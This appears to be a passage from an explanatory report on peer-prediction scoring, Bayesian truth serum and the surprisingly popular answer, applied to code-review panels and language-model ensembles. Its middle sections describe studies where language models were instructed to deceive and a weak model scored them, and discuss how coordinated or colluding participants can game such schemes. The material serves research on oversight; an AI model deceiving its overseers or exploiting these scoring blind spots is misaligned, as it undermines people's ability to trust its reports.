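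Schemes that use many tasks can remove the profit from always giving one answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed such a scheme in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and Radanovic and colleagues extended the idea to any number of answers. They calculate *R*(*x*) from the reports on all the tasks, leaving out the worker's own, and pay 1/*R*(*x*) − 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. If everyone always writes "flaw", *R* is 1 and each match pays nothing. A worker who guesses matches with probability *R*(*x*), so her average payment is

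*R*(*x*)(1/*R*(*x*) − 1) − (1 − *R*(*x*)) = 0.

Using the reports themselves also closes a loophole in the basic serum that rewards a team for always objecting. With a fixed *R* of 10% for "flaw", each member of such a team would earn 10 per patch, compared with 1.11 if everyone approved.

In an example by Radanovic and colleagues, 40 workers answer ten questions, four to each question. Half of all answers are *a* and a tenth are *c*. On the one question whose correct answer is *c*, two workers say *c*, one says *a* and one says *b*. A fifth worker would earn 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 on average by saying *c* and −0.5 by saying *a*. The correct answer is the most common one for all ten questions, so the example doesn't include a correct minority. But if three of the four workers had wrongly said *a* and only one had said *c*, then with *R* adjusted for the change, a fifth worker would still earn 2.33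 on average by saying *c* and only 0.36 by saying *a*. A second worker who finds the right answer therefore has good reason to report it, provided she expects that someone else has found it too.

Workers can still coordinate on something that varies from task to task. Suppose 90% of patches contain a reassuring comment, and every reviewer approves those patches and objects to the rest. Their verdicts always match, and each reviewer earns an average of 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 9 = 1 per patch, the most this scheme can pay a whole team when there are two verdicts. Reviewers who read carefully would earn less, as the careful readers did among Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's students.

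### Jurors who share the majority's winnings

Some dispute-resolution systems take the majority's verdict as final and use it to decide which jurors get paid. One is Kleros, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain and has reportedly settled more than a thousand disputes. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2023) analyse several such payment rules in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*. In one that resembles Kleros's, the majority share an award and the minority share a loss. If the award and the loss are each 100 and five jurors split four to one, each member of the majority gains 25 and the dissenter loses 100. If a second juror joins the dissenter, they lose 50 each.

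In their model, jurors care only about money and effort. Working harder makes *well-informed* jurors more likely to reach the right opinion and *misinformed* jurors less likely to. No juror knows which kind she is, but each can compare her opinions on similar past cases with the verdicts. She votes according to her opinion if they usually match and against it if they usually conflict.

This can work well when most jurors are well informed, because the misinformed ones learn to vote against their own mistaken opinions. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach find support for this in simulations with suitable payments. But they also prove that every equilibrium has a mirror image in which jurors make the same effort and cast the opposite votes. If the majority is right 90% of the time in one, it is wrong 90% of the time in the other. Jurors earn the same in both, so the payments give them no reason to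 prefer the accurate one.

In the wrong version, a well-informed juror sees that past verdicts contradict her and learns to vote against the evidence. Whatever the payments, there is also an equilibrium in which no juror makes an effort, because studying a case can't help a juror match colleagues who vote at random.

### Using a weak model to score stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Their scheme scores one participant, the *source*, by how much its answer helps a separate *expert* model predict the answer of another participant, the *target*. The source's score is

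log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The participants take turns as source and target, and the scheme adds up each one's scores as a source. The scheme gives the expert a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, then a new question. The expert calculates how likely it would be to write the target's exact answer, both when the source's answer is provided and when it isn't, and never has to decide which answer is right.

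The idea is that someone who knows more can predict the mistakes of someone who knows less. Slides for a talk on the paper by Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. The answer is four, though three seems obvious, and the people who set the question for an American college-entrance test in 1982 got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, but someone who thinks it is three is unlikely to expect anyone to say four.

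This lets the fifth reviewer earn a reward even if nobody agrees with her, but whether she does depends on how the expert interprets her report. Suppose the expert initially gives each colleague a 10% chance of reporting a flaw. If her objection leads it to raise this to 40%, she scores ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for each colleague who approves. If the expert instead predicts that the comment will fool the others and lowers its estimate to 3%, she scores ln(0.97/0.9) = 0.07 for each. However, a reviewer who approved the patch and quoted the comment might improve the expert's predictions just as much. The scheme rewards her for helping to predict her colleagues' mistake, which she may be able to do without revealing the flaw.

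Qiu and colleagues assume a common prior in their first theorem and prove that honesty by all participants and experts is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. An honest source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Altering an answer without new evidence can't increase the mutual information. If everyone always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help and every score is zero, even though this strategy worked well in the Halloween game.

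### What the training test shows about a minority

To test the scheme in training, Qiu and colleagues collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which they had told to deceive. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the scheme had no access to the correct answers. The researchers first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge model with seven billion parameters.

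This is good evidence that a very weak model can supply a useful reward without knowing the right answers. But three of the four participants were honest, so a reward for resembling the majority would also have favoured the truth. The experiment shows that the scheme can penalise a deceptive minority, but it can't show how the scheme would treat a truthful one.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers in separate tests, which scored answers without training anyone on the scores.

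| Deceivers among four participants | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 0.36 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest participants score higher | Honest participants score higher |
| Two | Deceivers score higher | Honest participants score higher |
| Three | Deceivers score higher | Mixed results |

With the larger expert, a lone honest participant would have done as badly as one rewarded for agreement. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching to deception. With the smaller expert, honesty scored higher on average, even when the other three participants were deceiving. A lone honest participant might therefore score lower than the deceivers and still have no reason to join them.

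Applying this directly to the patch review would be risky. Each deceiver had to invent a convincing false answer, and three deceivers may well have invented different ones. The reviewers who trusted the comment all made the same mistake, so the expert has a much more consistent majority to predict.

A test of ordinary correctness is closer to their situation, because it included honest mistakes. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between scores and correct answers for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion one and −0.16 with a 7-billion one, so the largest expert gave correct answers lower scores than wrong ones on average. When a 7-billion-parameter judge rated the answers instead, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good measure tends to correlate weakly with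 a yes-or-no outcome, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations.

Results also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each field, the correlation between the two was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Widely shared misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, though the researchers didn't test this.

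### Why a weaker expert can do better

In another set of tests, the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. Peer prediction distinguished honest from deceptive answers better as the gap in size grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

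Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror, the source to an informant and the target to a defendant. The less able the juror is to work out the case alone, the more they rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps more and a lying one does more damage. This widens the gap between the honest and lying informants' scores.

The pattern isn't perfectly regular. With one honest and one deceptive copy of a 3-billion-parameter model, a 0.36-billion expert scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. With two copies of a 7-billion model from the same family, a 3-billion expert did so on only 44%, which is below chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. Since the wrong expert can reverse the ranking, a team would still need some known answers before relying on the scores. The set should include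 questions that most participants get wrong, because otherwise the team could choose an expert that merely follows the majority.

The researchers also ran two tests to rule out simple resemblance as the explanation. One used three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and the other used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Small experts again did better than large ones in both tests. However, neither test put honest participants in a minority.

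### Different beliefs and unshared knowledge

The second theorem drops the common prior. It covers participants and experts whose beliefs differ but come from the same population, and shows that honesty is close to an equilibrium if both groups are large enough. With *n* participants and *m* experts, it is enough that both numbers are at least

(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*).

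Here *I*₀ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, *L*₀ limits how far people's beliefs can differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − *δ*, and *ε* is the most anyone can gain on average by lying. Suppose *I*₀ and *L*₀ are both 1, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7. For a yes-or-no question with *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance that a panel of five would.

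Neither theorem rules out collusion, because both consider one participant changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's comparison partner at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious cases to an outside expert. Random partners make it harder for two friends to help each other, but they don't help when the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. Copies of one model could do that without any communication, because they share the same tendencies.

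The hardest case for the fifth reviewer is being the only one who knows something, even when nobody is colluding. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant has no incentive to report such information if it is unrelated to anything the target or the expert knows. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that nobody can be sure she is the only one who knows it. But they describe this remedy and a similar one for collusion as more like heuristics than robust solutions.

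Having more colleagues wouldn't by itself help her much. If each colleague has a 5% chance of finding the overflow, the chance that at least one finds it rises from 19% with four colleagues to 71% with 24. But under the peer truth serum, her average payment for objecting stays at 0.5, because a randomly chosen colleague still has only a 5% chance of agreeing with her.

Diversity among her colleagues could raise her reward for objecting. Suppose half of them are testers who ignore the comments, feed the program damaged files, and find overflows like this one 40% of the time. The average chance of a match rises to 22.5%. If the usual rate of objections is still 10%, she earns 2.25 by objecting and 0.86 by approving. The team could get this effect by comparing her report with the work of people who use different methods, even if most of its reviewers still relied on the comment.

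## The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

The peer truth serum compares the number of objections to a patch with the usual number, so the fifth reviewer earns more by approving if she expects fewer objections than usual. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, instead compares the number of objections with the number the reviewers predict for that patch.

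Each reviewer reports her own answer and her prediction of how everyone will answer. If she gives answer *k*, her score is

ln(*f*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*f*ⱼ).

Here *f*ₖ is the share of reviewers who gave answer *k*, *m*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and *p*ⱼ is the share she predicted for answer *j*. The first term, the *information score*, is positive if her answer is more common than the group predicted. The second, the *prediction score*, is zero if her prediction was exactly right and negative otherwise, and *α* sets its weight.

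Suppose 20% of reviewers report a flaw and all of them made the same prediction.

| Predicted share reporting a flaw | Information score for reporting a flaw | Information score for approving | Prediction score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ln 2 = 0.69 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.41 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

When 20% of the group objects, the objectors earn more than the approvers if the group predicted that 10% would object, but less if it predicted 30%.

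Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that if *α* is 1, the scores of the whole group always add up to zero. Reviewers therefore can't raise their total score by agreeing to give the same answer, the way the players in the Halloween game did. Agreeing doesn't lower their total either, and Lehmann notes that some dishonest equilibria score at least as well as honesty.

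### Why a rare view looks underestimated

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the incentive with a survey about exaggerating tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't, and everyone knows this. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer "yes", because the average prediction includes the lower guesses of people who haven't. She expects this even if she thinks most people will answer "no". By the same reasoning, someone who has never exaggerated expects the group to underestimate "no".

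The same reasoning works for patches. Suppose half of all patches like this one have a hidden flaw. When there is a flaw, 20% of reviewers find it, and when there isn't, 2% report one by mistake. If the reviewers know these figures, one who finds a flaw is 91% sure it is real and predicts that 18% of her colleagues will report one. A reviewer who finds nothing predicts 10%. In a large group, the finder's average information score is 0.36 if she objects and −0.08 if she approves. A reviewer who finds nothing averages −0.64 if she objects and about zero if she approves.

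The serum can therefore reward the fifth reviewer even if she expects only 5% of her colleagues to object, provided the approvers predict fewer, say 1%. But if they predict 10% out of habit, her objection will be less common than predicted, and making it will lower her score.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium under two main assumptions, one of which is that everyone shares a common prior. This ensures that people who saw the same thing make the same prediction, and that people who found a flaw predict more objections than those who didn't. A reviewer who found nothing but thinks her colleagues complain about everything doesn't fit this pattern. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people share a prior, since like-minded people's predictions vary considerably. Lehmann adds that respondents in other studies often started from very different beliefs.

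The proof also assumes a group so large that one person's answer hardly changes the shares. On a panel of five, a single objection makes up 20% of the answers. If everyone predicted that 10% would object, a lone objector earns 0.69 whether the overflow she reports is real or invented, so every reviewer has a reason to object to every patch.

### A version for small groups

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, gives an example in which the original serum rewards lying. Three people each have a good or bad experience. There is a 70% chance that good experiences are common (80% of people have one) and a 30% chance that they are rare (10% do). Someone who has a good experience scores −0.45 on average for reporting it and 0.30 for claiming a bad one.

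Their *robust* serum makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more. To score a reviewer, it takes one colleague's prediction, raises it if the reviewer reports a flaw or lowers it by the same amount if she approves, and scores the result as a forecast of a second colleague's answer. The adjustment equals the prediction's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the adjusted forecast is *y*, the reviewer earns 2*y* − *y*² if the second colleague reports a flaw and 1 − *y*² if not. The serum also scores her own prediction by the same rule, so her total is always between 0 and 2.

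Suppose the first colleague predicted that 10% would report a flaw. Objecting moves the forecast to 20%, and approving moves it to zero.

| | The other colleague reports a flaw | The other colleague approves |
|---|---|---|
| She objects | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| She approves | 0 | 1 |

She does better by objecting whenever she thinks the other colleague has more than a 10% chance of reporting a flaw. If she objects alone, she earns 0.96 instead of 1, a small loss. But she never profits from being in the minority, which is why Mytsyk and colleagues class this version as rewarding agreement rather than surprise. The incentive is also weak. If she thinks the chance is 30%, she gains only 0.08 on average by objecting, so the team would have to multiply the payments by 125 to cover the 10 that writing the objection costs her.

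The robust serum handles only two possible answers and still assumes a common prior. In another 2012 paper, Witkowski and Parkes dropped that assumption by asking people for predictions before and after they make their observation. This isn't possible in an opinion poll, because people have already formed their opinions, but a team could easily ask for predictions before anyone opens the code.

### From honest opinions to the right answer

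An honest answer can still be wrong. The four reviewers who trusted the comment believe the patch is sound, so a scheme that elicits honest answers will record four approvals.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to pick the *surprisingly popular answer*, the one whose actual share of votes most exceeds its predicted share. Its main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes thought almost everyone would agree, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share, so the rule picks "no", which is correct. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method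 to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports that, for a similar question about Seattle, 68% of people wrongly called it the capital of Washington, but the average prediction for that answer was 89%.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People know these figures but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that somewhere between 60% and 90% will say "yes". If the actual share is 60%, it must be below the average prediction, even though "yes" wins the vote.

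Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer, even when voters are perfectly rational. They construct idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people voting yes | 67% | 67% |
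| Confidence of people voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

The proof for questions with two answers assumes an unlimited number of voters who know how the vote would divide in each possible world. Each voter's private evidence must be independent of the others' given the truth, and all voters must use the same threshold of confidence to choose an answer. Under these assumptions, the average prediction underestimates the correct answer's share of the vote unless everyone votes for it. With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated formula. It also requires that people who vote for an answer think it more likely than anyone else does.

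Evidence that everyone knows they share, such as the comment in the patch, doesn't violate these conditions. A majority vote counts the comment once for every reviewer who trusted it. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this by using reviewers' predictions, since reviewers who know how reassuring the comment is will expect many approvals whether or not the patch is sound. The rule doesn't correct for a mistake that people share without realising it, like the false assumption about OpenSSL that more than eighty of Agarwal's agents made.

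The rule also depends on the minority foreseeing the majority's mistake. Suppose 68% of people say Seattle is the capital and predict that 90% will agree. The rule picks the right answer as long as the other 32% predict, on average, that more than about 21% will say Seattle. If they assume almost everyone knows the capital is Olympia and predict only 10%, the average prediction falls to 64%, below the actual 68%, and the rule picks Seattle. The fifth reviewer wouldn't underestimate the majority in this way, because she knows how misleading the comment is.

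Her panel is too small for the proof to apply, however. With the earlier figures for patches, when at most one of the five reviewers objects, they predict on average that 10% to 12% of the votes will be objections. A single objection is 20% of the votes, so it is always enough to reject the patch. The rule would reject 67% of flawed patches, compared with 6% for a majority vote, but also 10% of sound ones. With 20 reviewers, rejection would take three objections, and the rule would reject 79% of flawed patches and fewer than 1% of sound ones.

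Reviewers who care about the outcome could manipulate the rule by predicting too few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the truth serum, which penalises inaccurate predictions. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) similarly combines a method for finding the right answer with payments that make honest reports an equilibrium.

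### Capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students, answered 50 questions about state capitals, and 39 online workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

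Overall, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn a majority. Where people also reported their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though that difference was not statistically significant.

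The artworks show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that same knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Similarly, if reviewers know that most patches are sound, it may be hard to get a majority to call any patch flawed.

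These questions gave the rule more chances to correct the majority than ordinary ones would. The researchers asked about each state's most populous city, which is often not the capital, and chose general-knowledge questions so that the majority would get about half of them wrong. In their simulations of randomly generated problems, a majority vote was right 86% of the time. Even with ideal voters, a study with 50 problems and 30 people would have found a significant advantage for their rule only about 40% of the time.

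### Forecasts of games and elections

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on all 256 games of an American football season. Each week they recruited 100 online workers and used the predictions of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 18 people on average. They reported that the rule picked 174 winners, slightly more than the majority's 172.5, with ties counting as half. They later found a coding error, and their *Corrigendum* lowered the rule's figure to 170, so the majority did slightly better.

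Noise can lead the rule to a wrong answer. In one case, only 22% of people picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but people predicted on average that 20% would, so the rule chose the Browns. The Steelers won. People also predicted one another's answers poorly, with a correlation of about 0.3 between predicted and actual agreement.

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further tests, which they preregistered. They used a knowledge quiz to identify experts in the first two and recruited participants mainly from basketball and betting forums for the third.

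| Forecasts | People | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| | Students with high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | People with high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Everyone | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Across the basketball forecasters and the two groups with high quiz scores, the rule gained only 12.5 correct forecasts out of 791. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which used statistical models, beat the rule on all three sets.

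The rule probably did better on state capitals than on football forecasts because some people knew the capitals. Nobody knows who will win next Sunday's game, so a minority that expects an upset may have no better information than the majority. An objection to a patch is more like a question about a capital, since a reviewer who traces the callers can know that function 7 skips the check. An objection that a research technique won't generalise is more like a football forecast, because the reviewer may know no more than anyone else.

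### Whether the serum makes people honest

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum's payments by asking people which names and terms they recognised. In their first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items, a third of which the researchers had invented. In the serum group, the top-scoring third of participants earned $25 each, while in the control group a randomly chosen third earned the same amount. The researchers also offered some people in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

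Without the serum, the 10 cents led people to claim more invented items. With the serum, people claimed fewer than the control group, even when paid to exaggerate, and recognised about as many real items. They also spent nearly a minute longer on the survey, which suggests they took more care.

The researchers had told the participants, however, that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it and published it in *Science*. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it would work just as well without the serum, provided people believed it. Most experiments on the serum have the same weakness. Two experiments that Lehmann describes compared imaginary donations with real ones.

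| | Imaginary donation | Imaginary donation, serum group | Real donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings people would give (Weaver and Prelec) | 77% | 47% | 44% |
| Share of people voting to donate (Barrage and Lee, 2010) | 81% | 66% | 40% |

Promising people that honest answers would earn them more removed most of the exaggeration in Weaver and Prelec's experiment but less than half of it in Barrage and Lee's. In a 2022 study by Baillon and colleagues, the promise did not change people's answers about their health, well-being and language skills.

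Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is a better test of the serum itself, because people saw their scores but got no explanation. They claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores. But showing people their scores added little to the effect of the promise in a 2017 experiment by Frank and colleagues, where people reported coin flips and dice rolls and could earn more by lying.

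In all these experiments, people reported something about themselves or a result that only they had seen. A reviewer who objects to a patch also risks being wrong about something her colleagues can examine. The promise that honesty will be rewarded may also be false for her, because it is guaranteed only if the other reviewers are honest and the method's assumptions hold. Lehmann mentions a study in which honest respondents did not earn the most. A team that kept making the promise could lose its reviewers' trust when they compared their scores.

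*Peer betting*, a simpler relative of the serum, lets people see exactly how they will be paid. In effect, they bet on whether more than a set share of the others will give the same answer as they do. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested it by asking people which of two boxes of marbles the researchers had chosen. Before answering, people could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the chosen box. People paid by peer betting did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people paid for the right answer. Doing more tasks made their answers more accurate. Tracing the callers is similar work, so a team that can't check every patch might get reviewers to do more of it with a bet they understand than with a score they have to take on trust.

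## Tests of surprise-based scoring on language models

With language models in place of the team's five reviewers, the surprisingly popular rule could help only if at least one model detected the overflow when the others missed it and the models' predictions accounted for how many would miss it. The proof's independence condition is also doubtful for models trained on much the same text.

### How often models make the same mistake

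*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong options at random would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded other models' answers, it underrated models stronger than itself. It overrated weaker ones because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

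Comparing shared mistakes with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. The 38 models they tested still shared more mistakes than expected. Pairs of models tended to share fewer mistakes when their open-ended replies differed more in how the text was put together, as measured with a compression program. The excess of shared mistakes was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the replies hardly mattered. They didn't test whether a panel of dissimilar models gives better answers.

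Using models from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged which of two answers was better, the correlation between their errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a leading model and an open-weight one. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, which may be why the most independent panels didn't always give the best majority vote. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three leading companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

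In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 of them and none found anything in 19. Adding a second model's findings to the first's mostly added false alarms. If every model misses the image-file overflow, no voting or payment rule can recover it.

On other tasks, at least one model is usually right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. But if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right about 99% of the time. The 98.4% therefore doesn't rule out lucky guesses on some questions, and it doesn't show that the correct models predicted the others' errors.

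### Asking models to predict one another

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each of 335 yes-or-no questions, they drew 25 answers per model at each of two randomness settings. In separate prompts, they asked the models what percentage of language models would say yes. The table gives the range of accuracy across models at the higher randomness setting, with each panel made up of one model's 25 answers.

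| Questions | One answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |
| 100 factual questions | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| 100 forecasts | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |
| 100 common-sense questions (four models) | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |

No rule was reliably better than taking a single answer. Weighting votes by confidence or by predicted popularity didn't help consistently, and neither did pooling all five models into a panel of 125 votes. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of eight to ten points, so the tests could have missed a modest gain. In the common-sense results, three of the four models lost between 23 and 24 points when the researchers counted votes. Such similar losses suggest a difference in how the researchers collected or scored the answers more than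 an effect of voting.

On the expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprise-based rule's answer was right 80% of the time. This doesn't make reversal a useful method, because the exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. A model's first answer to the remaining ones is therefore often wrong, and reversing a plain majority vote would have done about as well. The result also covers only 35 questions. An appendix to the paper describes large gains from the unreversed rule on these questions, but the paper's figures contradict this.

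Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models predicted one another's answers much more accurately than they judged the truth. Accurate predictions leave little surprise for the rule to use. Suppose 90% of answers call the image-file patch sound because of the comment. The rule approves the patch if the models predicted 88% on average and rejects it if they predicted 92%, but a difference that small can arise even if no model traced the callers. When all the answers come from one model, a dissenting answer may result only from random sampling. Changing the randomness setting changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

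To test whether shared knowledge explains why models agree, the researchers asked them to choose A, B, C or D in response to 10,000 strings of random characters. There was no right answer, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from each model's general letter preferences and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge therefore can't be the only cause. The test doesn't measure how much the other causes contribute to mistakes on real questions, and they may matter mostly for weak models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single model with one billion parameters.

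### Why voting works better in mathematics

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, found that majority voting on mathematics and science problems generally became more accurate as they drew more answers. With unlimited votes, two models would separately score 90.0% and 73.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and a mixture of the two would score 93.3%. Their method of choosing the mixture needs problems with known answers.

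The success of voting in mathematics is better explained by how much wrong answers differ from one another. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to programs that can check the answers, but a majority vote doesn't use such a program. A right answer that 40% of attempts reach will win if the wrong ones are scattered, but will always lose on a yes-or-no question, where every wrong answer is the same. In their own measurements, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of a model's wrong answers on MATH, but only 20% to 63% on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

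Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because they considered such questions the most favourable case for voting, but in this respect yes-or-no questions are the least favourable. A review team could avoid the problem by asking each reviewer to name the faulty function instead of voting on the patch. False alarms would probably scatter across the functions, so two reports naming the same function would deserve attention even if most reviewers approved the patch.

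### Less accurate but better calibrated

In the test closest to the patch review, Liu (2026, *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*) had four language models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and every version of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The gap is small but statistically significant, and a test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

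The serum did improve *calibration*, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Calibration error was 21% to 32% lower than with a majority vote. Liu attributes this to the serum making the panel's scores less extreme, which sometimes changes a right verdict into a wrong one but also reduces overconfidence when the models agree. For example, if all four models approve a patch and such patches turn out to be sound 90% of the time, a more cautious score is more accurate than one that treats the unanimous vote as certain.

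A team could therefore let the vote decide and use the serum's score to choose which approvals to check. Liu's results are averages, so they don't show whether the score would select the patches with a correct lone objector. It may also be simpler to find the best reviewer and rely on it. In another test of code review, *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tried many ways of combining reviewers, and the best combination only tied the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5%.

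### When agreement should count for more

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a mathematical reason to expect the surprisingly popular rule to do worse than a majority vote with language models. They collect answers to many questions and calculate how often each model gives a certain answer when another model does. They use these frequencies in place of predictions from the models themselves, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the right answers.

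In their example, models A and B are always right about yes-or-no questions, while C and D guess. A quarter of the time, C and D both vote for the wrong answer, so the vote is tied. Because A and B always agree, each one's vote leads the rule to expect the other's. The rule predicts 2.33 votes for the right answer, but that answer gets only two, so the rule picks the wrong one. Overall, the rule is right 75% of the time, while a majority vote that breaks ties at random is right 87.5% of the time.

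Ai and colleagues' *inverse surprisingly popular rule* uses the predictions that would have followed if every model had given the opposite answer. In the tied case, this predicts 1.67 votes for the right answer. The right answer gets two, so the inverse rule picks it, and in this example the rule is always right. Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average lead over its benchmark is never smaller under the inverse rule than under a majority vote, and never smaller under a majority vote than under the ordinary rule. The proof assumes that every model does at least as well as guessing and that the models err independently given the truth. A larger average lead usually, but not always, means more right answers.

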